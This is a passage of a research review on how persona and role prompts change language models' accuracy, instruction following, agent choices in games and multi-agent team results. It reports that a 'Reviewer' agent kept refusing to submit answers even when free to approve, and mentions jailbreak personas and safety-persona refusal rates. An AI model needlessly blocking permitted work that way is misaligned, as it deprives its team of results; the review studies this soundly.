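Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert profiles could also lower accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert profile and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores open-ended answers out of ten, expert profiles raised scores in five of eight categories (writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information and science) and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities. A long "Safety Monitor" profile raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

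The MMLU baseline is the same as Qwen 2.5 7B's in the fuller results, where other models differ considerably. Each cell below gives the score without an added persona, followed by the score with a persona matched to the task. The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
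|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Recall fell in all five models. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of Llama's drop, because its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% that guessing would give. The persona may have stopped it from answering in the expected form. Randomly chosen personas lowered Llama's overall MMLU score almost as much, to 49.1%, so a mismatch between expert and question did not cause the drop.

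The claim about style is weaker. Mistral got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, but the margins of error for single categories are often around half a point, as large as many of the changes. Refusals rose in all three models that had no reasoning training, but a profile that describes a safety monitor comes close to an instruction to refuse. The personas in the jailbreaks Lu and colleagues studied had the opposite effect, so the content of a profile matters more than whether the model has one.

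Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They did not test this mechanism directly, but one of their examples is consistent with it. When asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice, Mistral gave the correct answer of 35/36 without a persona, but counted nine outcomes when assigned the persona of a mathematics expert.

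Their remedy, PRISM, tries to keep the benefits of a persona without the costs. The model first writes questions suited to each of twelve personas, and answers every question with and without the matching persona. It then acts as its own judge and compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times. The winning answers become training data for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, which learns to produce similar answers without any profile in the prompt. A second small component, the gate, learns which questions benefited. It reads the model's activations h(x) after the first layer and calculates

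R(x) = σ(W · h(x))

where W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If R(x) is at least 0.5 the adapter switches on, and otherwise the original model answers.

PRISM's gate sent only about 6% of MMLU questions to Qwen's adapter, but 73% to 78% of the safety questions. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 71.7% and its MT-Bench score rose to 7.76. Its refusal rate rose to 63.7%, about half the gain from the prompt. Llama's MMLU score also held, but its refusal rate did not improve. PRISM is useful for a developer who wants better answers, but not for one who needs the agent to stay in role as Dr Ruiz, because it removes the profile.

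### Deeper answers that follow fewer instructions

An expert profile can make answers to open-ended questions show more expertise, so people may think it works even when accuracy has not improved. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without an expert role chosen to fit each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five. Depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The roles slightly improved advice, for instance about chest pain, but made explanations of concepts worse.

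Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on real requests in which users had assigned a role, and on the same requests with the role removed. Both versions included rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. A judge model scored the expert depth of both sets of responses against the same checklist. The table shows the change when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

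| Model | Expert depth | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |

An expert profile can deepen an answer's content as well as change its vocabulary. One user wanted example code for predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without the words "as a data scientist" in the request, the model described a generic prediction program. When the researchers restored those words, the model added that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

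The loss in following instructions is the firmer result, because it does not depend on a judge's opinion and longer answers do not explain it. Unsupported details, such as invented statistics, also became slightly more common in most models, but this increase disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length. They could not determine whether the answers were more accurate, because the effect was positive or negative depending on which model judged them.

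The losses were largest for rules about the content of the answer and smaller for rules about its outer structure. This matters for agents because a harness can act on a request, such as a tool call, only if it arrives in the right form. Tool calls may therefore be less affected than the average losses of 17 to 30 points suggest, though the study did not test them.

### A report of large gains

The main evidence that expert profiles do improve accuracy comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The study combined expert roles with a request to think step by step, and reports gains of up to 44 percentage points across 20 models and seven benchmarks. Gemma 3 12B gained the most, rising from 23.2% to 67.3% on algebra problems with five answer options.

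That baseline is suspiciously low, since guessing would give 20% and the same model solved 85% of another set of mathematics problems without a role. The scoring program took the first piece of text that could be an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a role that changed the layout of the reply could have raised the score without making the model better at algebra. On a test of elementary science, the same model scored 85.4% with a plain question and 51.4% with a role.

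Khan and colleagues also report scores for only the best role and wording for each model and benchmark. For the open models, they tried two roles in three positions and compared the best of these six scores with two baselines. If only chance separated the eight scores, a role prompt would score highest three-quarters of the time. Across all models, the role prompts beat both baselines in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, gained 2.4 points over a plain question on the algebra problems and lost about one point on the other mathematics set.

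### Models trained to reason

None of these studies compared factual recall with and without an expert profile on the leading reasoning models of late 2026. Khan and colleagues excluded reasoning models. Hu and colleagues found that the two R1-based models they tested still lost accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, but improved in reasoning, coding and science on MT-Bench with nearly any persona, relevant or not. They attribute the improvement to the extra text, which may trigger the long chains of reasoning the models had learned to produce.

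Training on problems with checkable answers could also make a model less sensitive to its profile. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only when its final answer is correct. They considered a version in which the training prompts include personas. If a model is right with probability μ under some persona before training, their theory predicts that its accuracy afterwards will be

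α = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k is larger when the training is allowed to change the model more. With k = 9, a persona that starts at 50% reaches 90%, and one that starts at 25% reaches 75%. The weaker persona was half as accurate as the stronger one and is now five-sixths as accurate.

In practice, the usual version of this training, which does not include personas, raised accuracy but barely narrowed the gap between the best and worst personas. Oh and colleagues started from one model and measured its accuracy on competition mathematics under 16 personas. The scores ranged from 28.6% to 46.0% before training and from 34.0% to 49.6% after it. Mixing personas into the training narrowed the range to between 41.0% and 48.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions also narrowed it, to between 30.3% and 37.2%, but mainly by lowering the best scores.

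Standard training on correct answers also slightly weakened role-play, lowering the score on a test of how consistently a model stays in character from 3.19 to 3.06. The version of the training with personas raised the score to 3.41. Among released models, Qwen 3 32B, which was also trained on correct answers, was less convincing than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at solving mathematics problems as a kindergartener. A judge model rated Llama more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen in 33%.

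## How much does the profile matter beside the task and its incentives?

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem with one correct answer, an agent at work can usually reach a good result in several ways, such as by reading the documentation, asking a colleague or running a test. A profile could therefore change what the agent does without adding to its knowledge. The task and its incentives also affect these choices. Fixing a computer fault calls for different steps from tracing an infection, and a reward for speed gives the agent a reason to skip checks. Two studies from 2026 compared the profile with these other influences, and their results seem to conflict on which is stronger.

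### Three stories around the same game

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure but different stories. A student on a tropical island investigates a disease outbreak, a support engineer traces an IT fault, and a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages, which take the agent from the general type of problem to its solution. At every turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage, and at the start of a new stage its context contains only the instructions and its last answer.

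The researchers wrote ten personas based on theories of how people learn. One prefers conversation, another reads carefully and verifies, and another thinks about the big picture. Each profile had about 80 words of description and a short reminder for each stage, and it stayed the same in all three games. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided firm rules such as "always read before talking", because developers often describe a temperament and expect suitable behaviour to follow. (Some of the reminders come close to rules all the same. The conversational persona's began "Start with conversations to get oriented".)

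They ran seven cases of each game three times with every persona, on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's actions that were of each type, averaged over the ten personas. The remaining actions were moves between locations.

| Story | Read | Talk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24 | 29 | 6 |
| IT fault | 58 | 6 | 7 |
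| Diamond theft | 39 | 18 | 19 |

All three models read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. The researchers then used an analysis of variance to divide the differences between sessions into a part associated with the story, a part associated with the persona and a remainder. For reading, talking and testing, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. The persona accounted for more than the story only for movement in Llama, at 25% compared with 21%.

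These ratios depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose. A persona who refuses to speak to anyone, for example, would have raised the persona's share. The ratios also depend on what a study measures. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the scenario explained about 39% of the variation in answers to situational judgment tests, and the persona about 3.7%. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in ratings of how strongly models expressed it. A persona will usually show up in ratings designed to detect it, but it has less effect on a decision such as whether to open a server log, which depends mostly on the problem.

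In this experiment, the instructions for each game's story also told the agent that it was a student, an engineer or a detective. Because the role changed with the story, some of the story's effect may come from the role, and the design makes it impossible to tell how much.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to associations in the training data, such as the one between IT support and documentation. They argue that the agents were not adapting sensibly to each game, because the favoured action often failed to help. The evidence for this argument is mixed. In the IT game, sessions with more reading succeeded more often in all three models, with correlations of about 0.34. In the disease game, more talking was associated with less success in GPT-4o (−0.29) but slightly more in Llama (+0.18). In the mansion game, more testing correlated with less success in two of the models.

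Two further tests support the idea that the story itself changes behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA" and ran GPT-4o again. In the disease game, talking rose from 31% to 52% of its actions, so the word "talk" had not caused the preference. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only seven sessions per game. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) held the decision fixed more strictly by giving six older models identical positions in the board game Ludo, with either a neutral history or a story about a past conflict with an opponent. The story changed some of the models' moves.

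The persona can still matter within a single job. In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% with one persona to 100% with another. A developer who uses an agent only for IT support keeps the story constant, so the profile is one of the few things left to vary.

### Which parts of a persona carry over

A developer who reuses a profile for a new job needs to know whether its effects will survive the change of story. Wang and colleagues measured this with a behavioural consistency index. They described each session by 16 features, including the shares of the four actions, the number of turns and how often the agent revisited a location. For persona p, game g and feature f, they first calculated

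z(p, g, f) = (b(p, g, f) − μ(g, f)) / σ(g, f)

where b is the persona's average on that feature, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that game. This removes the overall effect of the story and leaves how the persona differs from the others. The index is the average correlation between a persona's profiles of z-scores in the three possible pairs of games:

BCI(p) = ⅓ [corr(z₁, z₂) + corr(z₁, z₃) + corr(z₂, z₃)]

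Here is an example with invented numbers and only four features. Suppose the average persona spends 30% of its actions talking in the disease game, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and ours spends 40%. Its z-score is +2. In the IT game the average is 6%, the standard deviation is 2 points and our persona talks 10% of the time, which is also +2. It talks far less than before but stands out from the others by the same amount. Its full set of scores might be:

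| Story | Talk | Read | Test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| IT fault | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Diamond theft | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each row adds up to zero, so the correlation between two rows is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths. For the first two rows this is (4 + 1 + 0 + 0) / (√6 × √6), or 0.83. The other two pairs give 0.41 and 0.82, so the average is 0.69. This persona is fairly consistent, mainly because it always talks more and reads less than the others.

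In the real data, the conversational persona scored 0.80 in Llama, 0.29 in GPT-OSS and 0.22 in GPT-4o. The big-picture persona averaged −0.13 across the models. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the scores were above 0.33. None of the ten personas scored above 0.33 in GPT-4o.

They also trained a classifier to recognise the personas in one game and tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, while guessing among ten personas gives 10%. This low score may reflect differences between the games rather than personas vanishing when the story changes. After training on the IT game, where agents hardly talk, the classifier labelled 97% of the sessions in the disease game as the conversational persona, because nearly every agent there was talkative by IT standards. The consistency index avoids this problem by subtracting each game's average, so it can find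 a persona that is more talkative than its peers in both games.

The classifier's accuracy rose to 21% with only the five most consistent personas. Wang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 10%, which is correct only if the classifier could still choose from all ten personas.

They attribute the differences to what they call behavioural anchors. A feature is an anchor for a persona if it differs from the game's average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in every game. "Prefers conversation" can produce an anchor because every game has an action called talking. "High-level thinking" doesn't correspond to any particular action, so the model may interpret it differently in each game. In Llama, the conversational persona had six anchors and the big-picture persona had none.

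The number of anchors accounted for 65% of the variation in consistency across models and personas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities measure whether a persona stands out in the same way in every game. The researchers therefore also tested the effect of changing a profile. They replaced the statement that the persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" with one that it "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". In 63 GPT-4o sessions with each version, the index fell 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01.

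The percentage exaggerates the result, since 0.22 was already below the level that chance can produce. Most of the fall came from one pair of games, the IT fault and the diamond theft, where the correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22. The rewrite also replaced plain English with jargon, which could have had an effect of its own. The talking scores are easier to interpret:

| Story | Original profile | Abstract profile |
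|---|---|---|
| Disease | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| IT fault | +0.88 | +0.34 |
| Diamond theft | +0.72 | +0.15 |

The persona talked more than average with either profile, but the difference was much smaller after the words about talking were removed. A second rewrite, for a persona who wants to examine every source, reportedly lowered the index from 0.86 to 0.37. That result is hard to interpret because the same persona scored about zero on the same model in the main experiment.

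Adding verbs to a profile may not help. The persona that examines every source had four action words and was one of the least consistent, apparently because its instructions apply equally to reading, talking and testing. The quick, intuitive persona had no action words and was among the most consistent. A phrase seems to influence behaviour when it favours some of the available actions over others.

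Explicit orders had a stronger effect, although the story still influenced how well GPT-4o followed them. When Wang and colleagues told it to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, that type became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game. The exception was the order to test in the mansion game, where the model tested no more than before, even though tests made up less than a fifth of its actions.

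### Four stakeholders and their payoffs

Personas had a much larger effect in Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), *When Identity Overrides Incentives*. Four agents act as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens, and each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or not, and the citizens can buy cheap or green products. Each agent has a payoff for each of the 16 possible outcomes. The outcome where all four choose the environmental option is called the Green Transition, and the outcome where none of them does is called the Tragedy of the Commons.

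The researchers checked whether the agents reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent could raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. In symbols, an outcome a* is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative choice aᵢ,

uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

where u is the payoff and a*₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone else. In a scenario about a debt crisis, the industrialist's payoffs include these:

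| What the other three do | Pollute | Produce cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation, no campaign, buy cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Regulate, campaign, buy green | 9.5 | 3.0 |

The Green Transition is not an equilibrium here, because the industrialist would gain 6.5 by switching to pollution. In the Tragedy, the industrialist would lose 15.5 by switching to clean production. The Tragedy is therefore an equilibrium if none of the other three would gain by switching alone, and the researchers built 12 of their 53 scenarios to meet this condition. In the other 41, the Green Transition is an equilibrium and the Tragedy is not.

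The researchers gave the agents personas, such as an industrialist "balancing profits and public scrutiny", in half the runs. They also showed the agents the payoffs in half the runs, and described the situation only in words in the other half. They ran every scenario five times under each of the four combinations of these two conditions. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an equilibrium.

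| Model and type of scenario | Payoffs hidden, persona | Payoffs hidden, no persona | Payoffs shown, persona | Payoffs shown, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: Qwen 2.5 32B | 89.3 | 96.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Green: Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Green: Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| Green: Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Tragedy: Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
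| Tragedy: Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios. The Qwen models regularly reached one only when they saw the payoffs and had no persona. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the incentives, and that the choice of persona can decide the outcome of a simulation.

Their most striking figure, Qwen 32B's fall from 96.1% to 16.6% in the Green scenarios, is the effect of letting the agents see the payoffs. The agents had no persona in either condition. When the payoffs were visible, removing the persona lowered the figure from 74.6% to 16.6%, a drop of 58 points. When they were hidden, removing it made little difference.

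A bigger problem is that removing a persona also added an instruction to follow the payoffs, so either change could have caused the shift. Agents without a persona were told they were "a player in a strategic game" and should choose an action "based on the payoff information provided". The four stakeholder profiles contained no such instruction. According to the main text, the role labels stayed in place in every condition, but the prompt in the appendix calls the agent "Player i". Action names such as regulating or campaigning would still have indicated roughly whom it represented.

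Qwen 32B mostly failed to find the equilibrium in the Green scenarios, which also casts doubt on the idea that it reasoned well about payoffs without its persona. "A player in a strategic game" is itself a short profile, and it may lead the model to act like the ruthless players in textbook examples. That would help in scenarios where selfish choices are stable and hurt in the rest. The payoff table may also have been too complicated for the model to use reliably.

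Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe the 65% and 90% as rates of reaching the Tragedy, but they counted any equilibrium in a Tragedy scenario. Their detailed results show no case in which all four agents made the selfish choice. Unless this is a recording error, the Qwen agents reached other equilibria.

### Why the persona was weak in one study and strong in the other

Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Wang and colleagues measured how often one agent took each kind of action, so a small change in behaviour produced a small change in the result. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's measure required four agents to make the right choices at once. If each agent independently follows its payoffs with probability p, all four do so with probability p⁴, which is 66% at p = 0.9 and 6% at p = 0.5. A single activist who campaigned in every run could keep the rate at zero even if the other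 three always followed their payoffs. There is some sign that the agents split in this way. With personas and visible payoffs, no run of a Tragedy scenario ended in either an equilibrium or a full Green Transition. In one published example from this condition, Qwen 7B's industrialist quoted its payoffs of 15 and 14 and chose to pollute.

The profiles also differed in how they related to the choices. A learning style gives an agent no reason to care whether a diamond thief is caught. The activist's profile describes a person who wants ambitious climate action, and it mentions campaigning, which is one of the two available actions. This is close to an ideal anchor in Wang and colleagues' terms, so their result would suggest a strong effect here.

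Payoffs are also incentives for a model only in a loose sense. The agent receives nothing when it scores 15. The score is text in its context, like the profile, and affects its choice only as far as the model treats a high score as a goal. An instruction to maximise the score can make the model do this, so it matters a lot that only some of the prompts contained one.

### Payoffs and personas in newer models

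The four models in the stakeholder experiment had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and stronger models handle visible payoffs much better. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents a choice between a safe reward for themselves and a costly act that helps a partner. The agent could answer its own question and keep 0.35, or pay a cost k to find out which of the partner's options was unsafe. Paying made the team succeed, and the agent received a share α of the value of that success, which was 1. For an agent that cares only about its own payoff, paying is worthwhile when

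α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, the agent should switch once its share is above 0.45. Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of the predicted point on average, Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030.

Claude Fable 5 did not switch. It paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying was against its own interest, although it correctly answered every question about which choice earned more. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Nobody had assigned it a persona, so this behaviour seems to come from its default character. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games, likewise finds differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models.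 A developer who adds a persona is therefore adding it to a default character that may already influence the model's choices more than the payoffs do. Malenfant's experiment tested no personas, so it cannot show whether one would have led Sol to choose against its payoffs.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combined personas with payoffs, using five smaller or mid-range models. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent's one-line profile was either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not the incentives, so an agent that only tries to minimise its penalties should play the same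 way at every scale.

The next table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models cooperated when assigned the cooperative persona than when assigned the selfish one. A negative number means they cooperated more when assigned the selfish persona.

| Model | All penalties at most 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
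| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

A one-line profile changed Qwen's behaviour greatly, but in the wrong direction. An error in the prompts may partly explain this. The games were in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. A selfish agent that took this literally would choose the option with the bigger numbers, which is the one that counts as cooperation. But two languages out of five can account for at most 40 percentage points of the difference, so there must be another cause as well. The prompts also set the game in a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police.

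Longer descriptions of personality may work more predictably. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that Sakai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 personalities based on the Big Five traits, and that agreeable personas led to cooperation in all three. In poker, by contrast, a persona made almost no difference to Claude Haiku, which scored 55.5% for adherence with a "tight-aggressive" persona and 53.1% with none (*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, 2026).

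Even the layout of a profile can matter more than the incentives. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. In another repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Both kinds of play can fit the persona, because defecting earns a player more in any single round, but two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round and two who always defect earn 1.

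The researchers repeated the comparison on three other models and found a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A developer who tested the profile only on DeepSeek would have concluded that the layout was harmless.

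## Do different roles and personalities make a team of agents work better?

The Virtual Lab, which a Stanford-led group described in *Nature* in 2025, is one of the best-known teams of agents with professional profiles. All its agents ran on GPT-4o, and each had a title, an area of expertise, a goal and a role in the project. A human researcher set the agenda. In a team meeting, the principal investigator agent opened the discussion, the specialists replied in turn and a critic looked for mistakes. The principal investigator then drew the answers together and asked questions for the next round. In an individual meeting, one agent worked on a narrower task, such as writing code, and could revise its work after comments from the critic.

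The team's job was to redesign nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, summarises the agents' method, which started from four known nanobodies. ESM, a language model for proteins, evaluated possible mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer then modelled the resulting structures, and a program called Rosetta refined them. A weighted score was used to rank the candidates and select 92 designs for the laboratory. Cells could make the proteins in quantity. A mutant of the nanobody Nb21 gained binding to the JN.1 and KP.3 variants, and a mutant of Ty1 gained binding to JN.1.

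These results show that the method can produce working molecules, but they do not isolate the effect of the personas. All 92 designs came from the same pipeline, and specialised programs did the modelling and scoring. An agent without the title of immunologist might have chosen the same programs. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the meetings with the same model, tools and number of turns but without the titles and areas of expertise, and test both sets of designs.

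This kind of comparison is easier when a program can check the results. Orogat and colleagues used this approach and found that professional labels alone barely improved the results, while an expert procedure improved them a lot. But their agents worked alone, and roles might still help a team by stopping its members from all doing the same job.

### What happens when a team loses its roles

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents running on the same model. A Planner broke each problem down, an Executor solved it and a Reviewer checked the answer. In the version without roles, all three agents received the same prompt, which began "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem." The speaking order and the maximum number of calls were the same in both versions. The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama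 3.3 70B on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems, and the first two also on 574 college science problems.

The roles divided the work. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84.6% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, which gave a final answer in 0% to 18% of first rounds with its role, depending on the model, and in 89% to 98% without it. The Planner's role prompt forbade it to answer, whereas the prompt without roles asked every agent for its current best answer. The jobs therefore stayed separate mainly because of an explicit rule, and a title such as "Planner" without that rule might have had much less effect.

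Dividing the work did not improve the team's first answer. Roles made no difference to Gemma's accuracy and little to Llama's, and GPT-OSS was five percentage points more accurate without them. This makes sense when one model plays every part, because handing the solution to the Executor adds no new ability. Yang and colleagues suggest GPT-OSS may have gained from three attempts at each problem, but they did not test this.

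### The Reviewer's control over feedback

The roles made a much bigger difference after a wrong answer. A team had up to six rounds, and in each round the third agent decided whether to submit the current answer to an evaluator, another model that had the correct solution. The run ended if the answer was right. Otherwise, the evaluator returned a hint that all three agents saw in the next round. If the third agent didn't submit the answer, the team continued without any outside information.

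Yang and colleagues call a run recovered if its first graded answer was wrong and its last was right. The table shows Gemma's recovery rates on the mathematics problems, including rates from a later experiment on 400 of those problems.

| Team | Problems in the experiment | Wrong first answers recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 1,600 | 22.2 |
| No roles | 1,600 | 60.9 |
| No roles, feedback withheld | 1,600 | 5.1 |
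| Roles | 400 | 19.8 |
| Roles, every answer submitted | 400 | 61.3 |
| No roles | 400 | 54.9 |

The team without roles also had higher final accuracy on the 1,600 problems, 92.1% compared with 84.6%. It recovered more often with the other models and on the science problems too.

The main reason seems to be that the Reviewer rarely approved an answer, probably because an agent whose job is to criticise tends to find faults. After a wrong first answer, Gemma's team with roles made an average of 1.27 submissions per run, and the team without roles made 3.20. In 84 of the 316 failed runs with roles, the team never submitted an answer. The Reviewer's prompt ruled out approving an answer in a round that followed a failure, but this rule applied to only 19% of its refusals. In later rounds where it was free to approve, it still refused 75% of the time, while the third agent in the team without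 roles refused 4% of the time.

The experiment on 400 problems supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues left the role prompts unchanged but submitted the team's answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided, and recovery tripled. This was a single run with one model, and they added it after seeing their main results. They also compared teams after an equal number of verdicts and found almost no difference in recovery, but many of those comparisons had to tie because a run that stops after one failed answer cannot recover.

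The evaluator in these experiments was free to use and had access to the solution when it wrote its hints. A software team with good automatic tests is in a similar position. The Virtual Lab was not, because every nanobody it sent to the laboratory took time and money to test, so a reluctant Reviewer could be an advantage there.

The row with feedback withheld shows how easily an experiment can overstate the effect of roles. In the team with roles, hints arrived through a slot in each role's prompt. A researcher who deleted the role prompts would also delete the hints, and would conclude that roles had raised recovery from 5.1% to 22.2%. A fair comparison has to give the team without roles the same hints by another route.

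Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the roles through the format of the messages. For example, the Planner had to fill in a form with no space for a final answer. With Llama, recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, but across the three models between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, because the agents kept producing messages that broke the format. Overall accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.8 points. Stronger models may be better at following a required format. In a test by Orogat and colleagues, Qwen 7B broke the format for plans on 84.7% of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 never broke it, but the plans did not make them more accurate.

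### Written roles and learned roles

A team with badly chosen roles can perform worse than one with no roles. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a three-agent team that answered questions by searching for documents and combining facts from them. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of questions.

| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
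|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Team without roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Team with hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Team with random role prompts | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Team with learned roles | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| Team with learned roles, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |

To produce the learned roles, the researchers grouped turns from earlier runs by what the agent had been doing, such as how often it searched and whether it found useful evidence, and by what tended to happen next. A program then converted each group into a written instruction with a name such as Researcher, Analyst or Verifier. In new runs, the Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst in 85.8% and the Verifier in 61.3%. These roles describe patterns of work from real runs, whereas a developer who writes roles by hand has to guess which patterns will be useful.

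The 11.5-point lead on MuSiQue over the team without roles probably overstates the benefit of the roles. The teams with learned roles were also trained differently, with rewards for useful individual turns as well as correct final answers. On the other set of questions, the team with learned roles did better than the one without roles even when those roles were in the wrong places. Two single agents from other projects, trained specifically to search, scored 33.0 and 47.5 on MuSiQue, although they started from different models.

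### Teams with mixed personalities

Developers can also give agents different temperaments, in the hope that a cautious agent will catch a bold one's mistakes. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) tested this on software teams. They combined nine personality types with six emotional states to make 54 profiles, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a description of 120 to 180 words for each combination of job and profile. For one Planner that was angry, outgoing and low in conscientiousness, Claude described a decisive, impatient style of planning.

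Teams of three agents then wrote programs for 282 problems or reviewed 377 changes to existing code. At first, all the agents in a team had the same profile. For each model and task, the researchers then took the three highest-scoring profiles and tried every way of assigning them to the three jobs. This gave 27 teams, 24 of them with mixed profiles. The table compares the best single-profile team with the best mixed team. The review score measures how closely a review's wording matches comments by human reviewers.

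| Model | Programs solved, best shared profile | Programs solved, best mixture | Review score, best shared profile | Review score, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 31 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
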